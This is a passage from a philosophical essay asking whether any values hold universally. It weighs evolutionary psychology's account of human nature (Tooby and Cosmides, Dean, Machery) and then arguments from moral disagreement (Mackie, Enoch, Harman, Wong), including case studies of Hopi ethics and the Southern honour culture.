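An example from Tooby and Cosmides shows a limit to how far their argument supports universalists. Suppose everyone has the same complex mechanism for controlling aggression, but genes affect how much provocation it takes to set it off. Some people would then inherit a "shorter fuse", so people would differ in how readily they attacked one another even though the mechanism was universal.

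Pity could vary in the same way. Suppose everyone compares a stranger's loss with what they would give up to prevent it, but Ana counts a stranger's loss at half the weight of her own and Ben counts it at a fifth. If helping means giving up 10 units of comfort, Ana helps whenever the stranger stands to lose more than 20 units, and Ben only when the stranger stands to lose more than 50. They agree about trivial losses and disasters, but when the loss is between 20 and 50, Ana thinks she should help and Ben thinks he needn't.

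A biologist would see the difference between Ana and Ben as a minor variation in a common design, but a moral philosopher would see it as a disagreement about values, because value priorities consist of weights like these. Tooby and Cosmides expect inherited differences to collect in the parts of the design that can vary without stopping it from working. Those may well be the parts that determine how much a person cares about strangers, custom or status.

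A universalist could reply that there are limits to how much people can vary in their concern for others, since people with no concern for anyone would have fared badly in small groups that depended on cooperation. This is plausible for the average person. But psychopaths have very little pity, so selection has not ensured that everyone has even a modest concern for others.

People with identical settings could also end up with different values, because the mechanisms respond to experience. Tooby and Cosmides include this in their theory by distinguishing a person's innate psychology, which they take to be universal, from the manifest psychology that develops from it in particular circumstances. For example, if every child had the same mechanism for admiring whatever their neighbours praised, it would produce whalers with strict rules of sharing in one place and independent-minded farmers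 in another.

In an experiment published in 1989, Cosmides asked people to imagine an island where married men have tattooed faces and sex outside marriage is taboo. The elders have ruled that a man may eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if he has a tattoo. Each participant saw four cards, each with what a man was eating on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other, and chose which to turn over to find out whether anyone had broken the rule. About 75% correctly chose the cards for the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In an earlier version of the puzzle by other researchers, where the rule linked letters with numbers, about 4% chose correctly. Cosmides concluded that natural selection had equipped people with a special mechanism for detecting cheats.

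Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, finds no good evidence for the mechanism for detecting cheaters that Cosmides proposes. Critics of her experiment point out that checking whether someone has broken a rule is a different logical task from checking whether a statement is true, which could explain why one version is easier. If Cosmides is right, though, the mechanism can apply to unfamiliar rules, since her participants enforced a foreign sexual taboo within minutes of reading about it. A mechanism that works on any rule people give it would help to explain why people everywhere disapprove of cheating, but they could still disagree about what counts as cheating.

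Buller also doubts the view, held by many evolutionary psychologists, that genes specify hundreds or thousands of separate mental mechanisms. A developing brain grows far more connections than it will keep, and experience determines which ones survive. Newborns, for example, look longer at any three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and they develop a specialised ability to recognise faces later, as they see more of them. Buller concludes that what evolved is the brain's flexibility and a few biases that guide early learning. He compares this with the immune system, which evolved the ability to make antibodies, though which antibodies a person has depends on the infections they have had.

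His evidence does not refute Tooby and Cosmides, who also say that mental mechanisms need the right experiences to develop. Selection can favour a process that reliably produces face recognition in any child who grows up among faces. Still, the more of the mind's structure depends on experience, the less a common inheritance determines what people value. Some widespread values might come from common experience. All children depend on adults, and nearly everyone sometimes has to share something scarce, so people could learn similar values from these situations without having genes for those values.

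### Could selection have produced different moral types?

Dean (2012), in *Evolution and Moral Diversity*, argues that we should expect evolution to have made people morally different. Human minds evolved in varied social environments, and no single psychological type would have done well in all of them. A trusting person does well among honest neighbours but loses out among cheats, while a suspicious person avoids being cheated but misses chances to cooperate. Dean thinks that selection therefore preserved several inherited types, each predisposed towards certain moral attitudes. He uses this to explain why people raised in the same culture disagree about morality and why their arguments so often end without agreement.

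Dean relies on frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better the rarer it is. The standard example is a model of animal conflict that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Two animals meet over a resource worth *V*. A "hawk" fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs *C*, and a "dove" retreats if the other animal attacks. Two hawks each win half the time and lose half the time, so on average each gets (*V* − *C*)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, and two doves get *V*/2 each. If a proportion *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

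hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

The two average payoffs are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. If the resource is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 8, the population settles at 25% hawks, and each type averages 0.75. If hawks increase to 40%, their average falls to 0 because they meet one another more often, while doves average 0.6. Selection then makes hawks rarer again, and it never eliminates either type.

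But the model doesn't show that hawks and doves must be different individuals. The population is just as stable if every animal plays hawk a quarter of the time. If animals can judge their chances, each may do better still by fighting when it is the larger and retreating when it is the smaller. Tooby and Cosmides expect this kind of solution to be more common, because a mechanism that responds to circumstances lets a person use the right strategy in each situation, whereas an inherited strategy is fixed. They also think that recombination would break up complex inherited types.

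That objection works against the idea of moral types with elaborately different minds, but Dean's argument requires only that selection could maintain different levels of trust or aggression within a single shared mechanism. People near the middle of the range, where most people are, would be at a slight disadvantage. Recombination does not prevent this, because many genes can each have a separate effect on a person's level of trust, and these effects add up.

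There is some evidence that moral and political attitudes are partly genetic. In 2005 John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing compared American twins' opinions on 28 political issues and estimated an average heritability of about a third. But heritable differences need not be useful. Slightly harmful mutations appear in every generation, and selection takes a long time to remove them, so some variation would exist even if no one had ever benefited from being unusual.

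The two explanations predict different patterns in genes. Frequency-dependent selection keeps variants from dying out, so the variants behind personality differences should be fairly common. If the differences come from a steady supply of harmful mutations, many of the variants should be rare. In 2012 Karin Verweij and colleagues tested this with personality questionnaires and DNA from about 8,000 people, and found that common variants accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation. Later studies found somewhat higher figures for some traits. These results favour mutation over frequency-dependent selection without ruling out Dean's explanation. They also concern temperament, which is only loosely related to moral opinions.

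If Dean is right, no upbringing would give everyone the same moral outlook. But how selection maintains different outlooks is not evidence of who is right. Hawks survive in the model because fighting benefits them when few others fight, which is irrelevant to whether they should take other animals' food.

### Ten thousand years of selection

In *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), the physicist Gregory Cochran and the anthropologist Henry Harpending dispute that human minds have stayed the same since people left Africa. They accept that new complex mechanisms have not had time to evolve. But small genetic changes can spread much faster, and farming created new dangers and larger populations for selection to act on. If the population grew from 250,000 people 60,000 years ago to 60 million 3,000 years ago, a given mutation would have appeared 240 times as often per generation by the later date.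 Cochran and Harpending infer that different populations probably have slightly different minds. They extended this argument to group differences in test scores, but the evidence does not require a genetic explanation for those differences.

Geneticists have since learned to read DNA from ancient skeletons, which has made it possible to check several of the book's claims.

| Claim | Later evidence |
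|---|---|
| Europeans evolved the ability to digest milk as adults within the last few thousand years | Supported: early farmers lacked the gene variant, which became common only after about 1000 BC |
| Selection made the skin of Europeans lighter after farming began | Largely supported, though some of the change came from migration |
| Modern humans interbred with Neanderthals | Supported: people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal ancestry |
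| Neanderthals may have passed on particular genes for brain size and speech | Not supported: the Neanderthals tested lacked the brain-size variant, and both species probably inherited the speech gene from a common ancestor |
| Evolution sped up about a hundredfold | Not confirmed, though selection has been widespread |

The evidence on how fast humans evolve is mixed. In 2011, Ryan Hernandez and colleagues searched for the traces that a new mutation leaves when it spreads rapidly through a whole population, and found that this had rarely happened in recent human evolution. But selection can also make existing variants more or less common without spreading them to everyone or eliminating them. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari and colleagues used DNA from more than 8,000 ancient people in Europe and the Middle East, and reported over 300 places in the genome where selection had changed how common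 variants were in the last 14,000 years. Some combinations of these variants now help to predict mental traits, including the risk of schizophrenia, but nobody knows how they affected people's minds in the Bronze Age.

Researchers have found it hard to establish recent selection on traits that depend on many genes, even easily measured ones like height. Several early studies reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with data less distorted by differences in ancestry, and most of the evidence disappeared. Honesty and obedience are much harder to measure than height, so claims that selection changed them in particular populations remain speculative.

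Tooby and Cosmides cite another reason to doubt that populations have different natures. About 85% of human genetic variation is among members of the same population, 8% is between populations within the same "race", and 7% is between "races". Cochran and Harpending answer that these figures are averages over the whole genome. They add that about 70% of genetic variation in dogs is within breeds, yet Great Danes and chihuahuas differ greatly. They are right that a particular trait can be an exception. In 2002 John Relethford estimated that 88% of the variation in human skin colour is between regions of the world, because dark skin was favoured where sunlight is strong and light skin where it is weak.

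Their example works less well for minds. In 2022 Kathleen Morrill and colleagues compared genetic data and owners' reports on thousands of dogs, and found that breed explained only about 9% of the differences in behaviour between individual dogs. Breed explained more of the differences in how readily dogs followed commands. Owners' reports are imprecise, so 9% may be too low, but the result shows that even deliberate breeding can leave most differences in temperament within breeds.

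Even if selection did make one population somewhat more patient or submissive than another, it would have changed the settings of a mechanism that all people share, as Tooby and Cosmides allow. The difference would also explain little moral disagreement, because most variation in values is within countries, and much of the variation between countries presumably comes from laws, schools and religion.

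### Is there a human nature at all?

In his 1986 paper *On Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hull objected to talk of a common human nature. He took a nature to be an essence, meaning a set of properties that all and only humans have and that makes them human. Biologists since Darwin have instead treated a species as a branch of a family tree, so an animal belongs to it by descent, whatever its traits. A child of human parents is therefore human even if the child never learns to speak.

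Hull regarded variation as essential to species, since selection cannot act unless members differ. All members of a species may share a property that no other animal has, but this is rare and accidental, and it may not last. Few members may have the most common version of every trait. Hull reported that, for several genes that determine blood groups, only about one person in 500 has the most common genotype for all of them. If half the population had the most common genotype at each of nine independent genes, for example, only one person in 512 would have it at all nine.

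Hull argued that biology provides no sense of "normal" that would support the claim, which a defender of essences might make, that all normal human beings share a nature. A trait does not count as normal just because it is common, as the blood groups show, and whether a gene is harmful often depends on the environment. A single copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people from malaria, so it is an advantage where malaria is present and useless elsewhere. Hull was also unconvinced that everyone has the same potential, for instance to use language. A child whose brain cannot support language could have spoken only if she had developed a different brain, and in that sense a chimpanzee could have spoken too.

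Hull's argument succeeds against essences, but it is compatible with most of what Tooby and Cosmides say. People with different blood groups have hearts that pump blood in the same way. Similarly, almost everyone could have the same mechanism for feeling pity, even though having it is not what makes them human. Universalists who want to include everyone still have to take the exceptions seriously, because "almost everyone" leaves some people out. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions too when he says that Einstein and a village idiot must have had nearly the same brain design, provided that the village idiot had no broken essential gene. Many people with severe intellectual disabilities have a genetic condition of this kind.

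*A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008) avoids Hull's objections by defining human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Examples include walking on two legs and feeling fear at unexpected noises. Some humans can lack these properties, other animals can share them, and they can change over time. Machery compares describing human nature to writing an entry in a field guide to birds. His definition excludes widespread beliefs that people learn from experience, such as the belief that water is wet.

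Some very general values easily meet his definition of human nature. Caring about one's children meets it if most people do so and evolution explains why. A detailed set of priorities is much less likely to meet it. Schwartz's ten values can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so it would be surprising if most people shared the same order. The definition also excludes traits that evolved in less than half of the species, such as menopause, a distinctive feature of human life that most human beings have not gone through.

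Machery considers the objection that his notion of human nature is too weak to deserve the name. People have wanted human nature to distinguish humans from other animals or to determine what a normal human being is like, and his version does neither. He replies that it still rules out some explanations. If favouring one's own group is part of human nature, for example, it can't be due entirely to upbringing.

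In *Sceptical Reflections on Human Nature*, a chapter of Hannon and Lewens's *Why We Disagree about Human Nature*, Sterelny agrees that philosophers can construct a notion of human nature consistent with evolution, but he doubts that it would explain very much. A contrast Machery draws between his own view and Aristotle's shows why. Aristotle thought people are alike because they have the same nature, whereas Machery says they have a common nature because they are alike in many ways. On Machery's view, saying that parents love their children because it is human nature tells us little more than that most parents do and that evolution is the reason. A proper explanation would describe the hormones, learning and evolutionary history involved, and could do so without mentioning human nature.

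### From a common nature to binding values

People with the same psychological mechanisms will have the same priorities only if those mechanisms are also similarly calibrated and receive similar information. Twin studies suggest that the calibration differs partly for genetic reasons, and people in different societies clearly learn different things. A shared human nature is better evidence for common concerns than for common priorities. Creatures who feel pain, raise helpless children and depend on one another are likely to care about safety, family and fair treatment in some form. This is consistent with the wide approval that Curry and colleagues found for helping relatives and returning favours. But biology doesn't determine how people should weigh these concerns when they conflict, as when a district clerk is deciding whether to hire his cousin.

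Even if evolution had given everyone the same priorities, their universal acceptance would not make them universally valid. Natural selection favours traits that help people or their relatives to reproduce, which Tooby and Cosmides warn is different from promoting happiness, social harmony or welfare. Selection could have made everyone put the comfort of their own group above the lives of strangers, but a stranger drowning in a river would still have a claim to be pulled out. Machery accepts that human nature, as he defines it, has no normative authority, and says that there is nothing wrong with lacking the properties that belong to it.

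Human nature is also an awkward standard for criticising anyone. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that telling someone her moral view is wrong because it is contrary to human nature is close to a contradiction, since no human being could hold a view that really was contrary to human nature. This argument does not hold if human nature is only what most people are like, because a minority can differ from it, but then the criticism only tells her that she is unusual.

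Aristotelians mean something different by human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* distinguishes claims about how people develop from claims about the mature form they ought to reach. Aristotle connected the two because he thought living things exist to realise their mature form. The philosopher Philippa Foot defended a modern version of this view in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She thought that a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective as a wolf, and that a person without justice or kindness is defective in a similar way, because people need these virtues to live well.

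Foot's view does not depend on how many people are just, so variation alone cannot refute it. The difficulty is saying what makes a way of life good for human beings. If the standard is reproductive success, a man who deceives women and abandons his children may meet it better than a devoted adoptive father. If the standard is a good human life in some richer sense, Foot needs to know what is valuable before she can say what people ought to be like. Facts about human needs can help her decide what a good life requires, but they do not explain why everyone has reason to care whether other people have one.

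Common desires would matter directly if, as some followers of Hume hold, all of a person's reasons depend on what that person cares about. If everyone cared about the welfare of strangers, everyone would then have a reason to promote it. But each person's reason would come from their own desire, not from how many people share it, so a psychopath who didn't care about strangers' welfare would have no such reason, even if everyone else cared about it.

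## Does moral disagreement show that no value holds for everyone?

People can share a human nature and still disagree about values, and some philosophers treat this disagreement as evidence that no value gives reasons to everyone. Their main opponents are moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If slavery is wrong in the realist's sense, it was wrong even in societies where nearly everyone approved of it.

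Disagreement about slavery does not by itself show that there is no truth about whether slavery is wrong. The crudest argument against moral realism claims that it does, because the ancient Greeks thought slavery was permissible and we think it is wrong. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that these premises show only that people have never all accepted the same view of slavery. The Greeks may simply have been mistaken. A critic could add the premise that neither side was mistaken, but nobody would grant it without already rejecting realism. The crude argument would also show that the Earth has no particular shape, because people once disagreed about whether it was flat.

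Enoch suspects that many people like the argument because it seems arrogant to tell another society that its morals are wrong. The risk of sounding arrogant is a reason to be careful about what we say, but it doesn't affect whether slavery is wrong. Tolerance also seems to be a universal value itself, so the demand for it is an odd basis for denying that such values exist.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

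In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a better argument. He accepted that disagreement alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they speculate from too little evidence, and moral disagreement has a different cause.

1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between groups and classes within a society.
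2. These differences could exist because moral codes reflect people's ways of life.
3. Or they could exist because people perceive objective values, but most people perceive them very badly.
4. Ways of life explain the differences better.
5. So there are probably no objective values for people to perceive.

For example, Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than living monogamously because they approve of it. If so, their approval is poor evidence that they have discovered something about marriage.

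The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* presents Mackie's argument from moral disagreement as an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept the hypothesis that best explains what we observe. Folke Tersman doubts that reading in the encyclopedia's *Moral Disagreement* (2021, revised March 2026). He notes that people could approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, whether or not monogamy is objectively good. Mackie's explanation therefore implies only that we can explain the variation in moral views without objective values, not that such values don't exist.

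That weaker result could still matter. Suppose villagers believe that a monster lives in their lake, and a historian discovers that grandmothers invented it to keep children away from the water. The lake might still contain a monster, but villagers who had no other evidence no longer have a reason to believe in it. Whether Mackie's explanation weakens the case for realism in the same way depends on what other evidence realists have.

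Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that observation does not support moral claims in the way it supports scientific ones. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks that a proton has gone by, the proton helps to explain what she saw. When a man sees children set fire to a cat and thinks it wrong, his upbringing seems enough to explain his reaction, whether or not the act really is wrong. Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts do explain things. For example, Hitler's depravity explains what he ordered, and so explains why we think him depraved. Harman could answer that Hitler's hatreds and ambitions already explain his orders. Philosophers still dispute whether depravity adds anything to that explanation.

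A more direct argument against realism assumes that people can discover objective values. David Wiggins said that people will agree on a truth if their circumstances are favourable. If so, disagreement between people in favourable circumstances counts against realism. Realists could reply that nobody can discover the moral truth, but then nobody would know which values hold for everyone. Most realists instead try to show that people disagree because their circumstances are unfavourable, or that they disagree less than they appear to.

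### Explaining disagreement away

| Source of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Different factual beliefs | Two voters disagree about the death penalty because only one thinks it prevents murders. |
| Different circumstances | Parents who cannot feed another baby abandon it, and parents with plenty of food would condemn them. |
| One principle, different customs | In a story told by Herodotus, Greeks burn their dead fathers and Callatians eat theirs, each out of respect. |
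| Self-interest | Planters who live off slave labour believe that slavery is permissible. |
| Poor reasoning | A salesman condemns lying but never asks whether his own advertisements are lies. |

People who share a moral principle can seem to disagree about it because their factual beliefs, circumstances or customs differ. Self-interest and poor reasoning can also lead people to accept different principles, but moral realists can explain this by saying that somebody has made a mistake, as they would in a disagreement about history.

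Enoch's main explanation for moral disagreement is self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that well-off people should give almost all their money to famine relief, and that failing to do so is nearly as bad as murder. Even if they are right, it is not surprising that almost everyone disagrees, since agreeing would mean either giving up one's possessions or thinking oneself a terrible person. Mathematicians rarely have as much to lose from a theorem, which helps explain why they disagree less. Self-interest would also produce the pattern that impressed Mackie, because people prefer not to condemn the way they live.

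This explanation works well for slavery, which white southerners defended more often than northerners did. It works less well for abortion, because for decades American men and women gave pollsters similar answers about it, even though women have more at stake.

Differences in factual belief can't explain all moral disagreement either. Enoch doubts that a Nazi would start to support human rights if someone taught him that Jews feel pain and humiliation as much as he does.

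Some realists reply that people on both sides of a moral dispute usually share the same values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Notre Dame, argues that this reply fails. The reply certainly doesn't help when people disagree about which shared values matter more. The two societies that judge the district clerk both value family and impartiality, but they disagree about whether he should hire his cousin.

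In *A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism*, Risberg and Tersman (2019) call a disagreement fundamental if it does not come from ignorance of the facts, bad reasoning or similar distortions. Philosophers have looked for fundamental disagreements in fieldwork and psychology experiments.

### The Hopi and their birds

In the 1940s the American philosopher Richard Brandt visited the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, to ask them what they considered right and wrong and why. He reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived long. One man told him that nobody objected, though Brandt thought most white Americans would.

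Brandt then looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference. The Hopi did not think that birds cannot feel pain, or that animals are rewarded after death for their suffering. If anything, they considered animals closer to human beings than white Americans did. He concluded that the two groups had a basic difference in attitude towards causing animals pain.

Most of the other explanations fit the case badly. A broken leg hurts a bird as much in Arizona as in Ohio, so different circumstances don't explain much of the disagreement. No family's livelihood depended on the game, so Hopi adults had little selfish reason to defend it. Rough play is also hard to interpret as the local way of being kind to birds.

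Poor reasoning is harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. Hopi adults may never have thought much about the birds, in which case their disagreement with white Americans was not a considered one. White Americans were hardly consistent, since many who would have stopped a child from tormenting a sparrow ate meat from slaughterhouses and enjoyed rodeos.

Michele Moody-Adams doubts that a study like Brandt's could identify a fundamental disagreement. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she builds on the psychologist Karl Duncker's 1939 point that two people who judge the same behaviour may understand it as different acts. Brandt could ask a Hopi father whether birds feel pain, but the father's understanding of the game might depend on many other beliefs about animals, children and the order of nature. An investigator who missed some of these beliefs could mistake a difference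 in understanding for a difference in values.

Moody-Adams also denies that a culture has a single moral outlook that a few informants could report. People in every society criticise and reinterpret their own customs. Some of the Hopi said Brandt's questions were hard, so he may sometimes have recorded opinions people formed on the spot.

These are good reasons not to treat the Hopi case as settled. But they would make it equally hard to show that two peoples fundamentally agree. If nobody can tell whether a Hopi father and a white American differ fundamentally about the birds, a universalist can't claim that they share a principle and apply it differently. Moody-Adams has weakened an argument against universal values but hasn't provided evidence that any exist.

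Her standard may also be too demanding. We often conclude that a neighbour has different values after asking far fewer questions than Brandt did, and we are presumably sometimes right.

### Insults in the American South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) looked for a fundamental disagreement within the United States, in research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. White men in the American South kill one another more often than white men in the North do. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Nisbett and Cohen reported that the difference was in killings that grew out of arguments, not in those committed during robberies and similar crimes. Southern white men were no more likely than Northern white men to approve of violence in general, but they were more likely to approve of it in self-defence or in response to an insult.

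In one experiment at the University of Michigan, a man working for the researchers bumped into each student in a corridor and called him an "asshole". The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in the southerners he insulted and by 33% in the northerners. The researchers also sent employers across the country letters from a fictional job applicant who had killed a man in a fight after the man slept with his fiancée and boasted about it in front of other people. Southern employers replied more warmly than northern ones. There was no such difference in replies to an applicant who had stolen cars.

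Nisbett and Cohen attributed the difference to history. Many of the South's white settlers came from herding societies in places such as Scotland. Thieves can take a herder's whole livelihood in one night, and where no sheriff is near, a reputation for violent revenge helps deter them.

Given this history, a realist could say that northerners and southerners share a principle about protecting one's family and apply it in different circumstances. That may have been true in the eighteenth century, but most southerners today keep no herds and can call the police. Doris and Plakias find the other explanations no better. Both groups know what an insult is and what a killing does. The code of honour endangers the men who follow it, so they don't obviously gain from believing in it, and there is no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners. Doris and Plakias therefore tentatively conclude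 that some of the disagreement would probably remain under ideal conditions.

The insult experiment is weak evidence of moral disagreement, because cortisol doesn't measure moral opinion. A man can be furious and still think he ought to walk away. The survey answers and the employers' letters are better evidence, but even the sympathetic employers were excusing a killing, which is different from thinking it right. Southerners could also believe that a man who ignores one insult will be insulted again, which would be a factual disagreement. Nobody has checked whether the two groups would still differ after discussing the evidence and the implications of their views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics consider this a serious gap.

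Demetriou's *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) rejects the explanation from cattle theft and describes honour as a system of rules for competing for prestige. On this account the disagreement is deeper than Nisbett and Cohen supposed, because the southerners are not applying a liberal principle of self-protection in an outdated way. But Demetriou does not conclude that realism is false. He thinks the principles of honour are plausible in some contexts and that more than one set of values may be sound. A realist who agreed could say that standing up for oneself and keeping the peace are both real values.

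Some difference therefore remains in both cases, but nobody has shown that it is fundamental. It also seems to be largely a difference in how much weight people give to a consideration. The Hopi and white Americans gave different weight to a bird's pain, and northerners and southerners disagree about how far an insult excuses violence.

### Harman's relativism

Harman, a moral relativist, compared morality with motion. A passenger in a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. In the same way, he thought, an act can be wrong relative to one moral framework and permissible relative to another, and no framework is the correct one.

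Harman thought that these frameworks arise from tacit bargaining between people with different amounts of power. This would explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to refuse to help. Everyone benefits from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose by a strict duty to help, since they would do most of the helping. Bargaining therefore produces a strict rule against harm and a much weaker duty to help. This explains a widespread moral belief without assuming that it is true, as Mackie's argument requires, though a realist could answer that harming people simply is worse.

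Harman's other argument starts from motivation.

1. A person ought morally to do something only if they would be motivated to do it under suitable conditions.
2. People's motives differ so much that no kind of act would motivate everyone, even under those conditions.
3. So no moral "ought" applies to everyone.

Harman accepted the implication that it would be false to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, though he thought we could still call Hitler evil. Enoch thinks this implication is a good reason to reject the first premise, and adds that nobody has a reason to accept the premise unless they are already suspicious of realism. This last claim is slightly too strong, since people with no view about realism can find the premise plausible. But Enoch is right that the argument depends mostly on the premise about motivation. If we accept it, the mere possibility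 of one person with no concern for others would rule out a universal duty to help others, however much real people agreed.

Relativists also have trouble explaining what people disagree about. Suppose Jane says that eating meat is wrong and Eric says it is not. If each is describing their own standards, both claims could be true, and they don't contradict each other. Relativists can say that Jane and Eric still clash over how they want people to behave. But they must also explain why learning that someone disagrees with us seems to give us a reason to reconsider (Sodoma 2023). Presumably it does because one of us may be mistaken, and relativism implies that neither of us has to be.

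Dogramaci (2021) criticizes the theory of meaning behind one of Harman's arguments. On that theory, the right interpretation of people is the one that makes as many of their beliefs true as possible, within certain limits. Harman used it to argue from moral disagreement to relativism, because two societies with very different moral beliefs could both be mostly right if they meant different things by "wrong". Dogramaci argues that the leading theories of meaning do not support this step, and that the argument does not refute common-sense realism.

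### Wong's several true moralities

In *Moral Relativity* (1984) and *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong defended a more moderate relativism. He thinks people developed morality mainly to help them cooperate and to help each person live a worthwhile life. Facts about human beings limit which moralities can do this. Any adequate morality must include some norm of returning favours, for example, because few people will go on helping those who never help them. Wong also holds that a morality must be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods, so one that keeps women obedient by telling them they can't reason would fail.

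Several moralities can meet these conditions. One might give priority to relationships and duties to the community, and another to individual rights. Wong calls it moral ambivalence when someone understands a rival ranking of values well enough to see how a reasonable and informed person could accept it, and then no longer sees her own ranking as the only correct one. A woman who thinks the clerk should hire the better applicant might feel this ambivalence after living among people who depend on their cousins when they are old or ill.

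Wong's theory fits the evidence on values well, because that evidence shows that people broadly approve of some kinds of behaviour but differ greatly in their priorities. Wong also concedes a good deal to universalists, since his limits apply to every human society.

The weak point in Wong's view is his account of what morality is for. A tyrant might say that its purpose is to keep his subjects quiet, and a morality based on useful lies could do that well. Wong needs a reason to prefer his own list of purposes, and pointing out that most people want to cooperate would not persuade the tyrant. Wong sounds like a realist if he says that the tyrant is simply wrong about what matters.

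Enoch's realism also allows some values to hold only within a particular culture, since it claims only that some moral truths are objective. He and Wong could agree that every society must reject slavery and that societies may differ about duties to cousins. They would still disagree about why slavery is wrong. Wong would appeal to human needs and to what people use morality for, whereas Enoch thinks the basic moral truths do not depend on any natural facts of this kind.

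### Can realists live with disagreement?

Critics of moral realism often say that some moral disagreements involve no fault on either side. Enoch answers with an example in which Joan and John, both intelligent, sober and careful, get different answers to the same long calculation. We can't see what either did wrong, yet we conclude that at least one made a mistake, because we already believe that the sum has one correct answer. A realist can draw the same conclusion when two sensible people disagree about whether to ban a drug. Insisting that neither person is mistaken assumes that realism is false.

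The comparison is fair but limited. Joan and John can check each other's work and will nearly always find the error, while people have checked one another's arguments about abortion for decades without finding an error that both sides recognise. Enoch concedes that apparently faultless disagreement has some force for someone undecided about realism.

How much moral disagreement should lower someone's confidence that objective values exist depends on how confident they were to begin with. Suppose the disagreement we observe is three times as likely if there are no objective values as it is if there are. This factor is invented, and no one knows the real one. Someone who began by thinking it 50% likely that objective values exist should then lower that to 25%, while someone who began at 90% should lower it only to 75%. The same evidence can therefore reasonably leave an undecided person doubtful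 and a person who was already convinced still fairly confident.

Enoch's own confidence has a different basis. He argues that people can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without assuming that some answers are really better than others, and that this entitles them to believe in objective reasons. If he is right, realists have the independent support that the villagers lacked for their monster. But the assumption might be false even if we can't deliberate without it.

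Other realists suggest that some moral questions have no determinate answer, just as there may be no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. This could explain why neither side ever wins the argument about abortion. Enoch doubts that this suggestion helps realists much. If the question has no answer, then both those who are sure that abortion is permissible and those who are sure that it is wrong are mistaken, so the realist has more errors to explain.

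He also argues that arguments from disagreement undermine themselves. Philosophers disagree about free will, whether numbers exist, and moral realism. In a 2020 survey of about 1,800 philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% rejected it or leaned against it. If disagreement among careful people showed that a question had no true answer, there would be no true answer about moral realism, or about whether the argument from disagreement is a good one.

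This is a decisive objection to the sweeping principle that persistent disagreement rules out truth. It is less effective against Mackie, who relied on the cause of moral disagreement and not just its existence. People's views about marriage seem to depend on how they live in a way that their views about numbers do not. Critics could also conclude only that people should be less sure of their moral opinions, and accept that the same applies to philosophical ones. That would weaken the critics' own case without showing that its conclusion is false.

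### Which universal values does the argument threaten?

Moral disagreement is evidence against universal acceptance and shared priorities, even without Mackie's argument. It is much weaker evidence against universal scope, because a rule against enslaving anyone covers everyone even if half the world rejects it.

Moral disagreement threatens universal values only if the critic can defend a further premise linking a value's validity to agreement or motivation. Even then, a realist needs only one value that is valid for everyone. People who disagree about eating meat may still agree that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, so a critic who starts from disputed cases has to explain why they cast doubt on undisputed ones.

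Some philosophers argue that moral disagreement casts doubt on moral knowledge. Suppose a woman correctly believes that slavery is wrong, having trusted her parents and thought about what they taught her. If a woman in ancient Athens used the same methods and reached the opposite view, the first woman could perhaps easily have been wrong, and her true belief may be too lucky to count as knowledge. She formed her belief that pain is bad by the same methods, so the doubt could extend to that belief too. Philosophers who argue this way have to explain what counts as the same method and how easily she could have ended up with the Athenian's belief. Enoch thinks the most serious problem for his theory is explaining how anyone could learn objective moral truths, but he points out that this problem would exist even if everyone agreed.

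Sarah McGrath argued more narrowly in 2008 that a person does not know a controversial moral claim if they have no more reason to think their opponents mistaken than themselves. She applied this to disputes over issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. Mark Boespflug replied in 2025 that surveys have found clear majorities on several of the issues that philosophers describe as evenly contested, so her argument would cast doubt on fewer beliefs. In the 2020 survey, 75% of philosophers considered capital punishment impermissible and 18% permissible, but they were almost evenly split on eating meat, with 48% accepting it and 45% opposed.

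A majority among philosophers is better evidence than a majority among people who have never considered the arguments. But most of those surveyed had similar educations and worked at universities in rich countries, so Mackie could say that their agreement also reflects a way of life.

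## Would people who differ come to agree if they reflected fully?

Ignorance, self-interest and careless thinking cause much moral disagreement, so many universalists expect people to agree once they overcome these faults. In one of the earliest careful discussions of this idea, *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume asked how one person's judgement of a poem could be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind. His answer treats differences in ability one way and differences in temperament and culture another.

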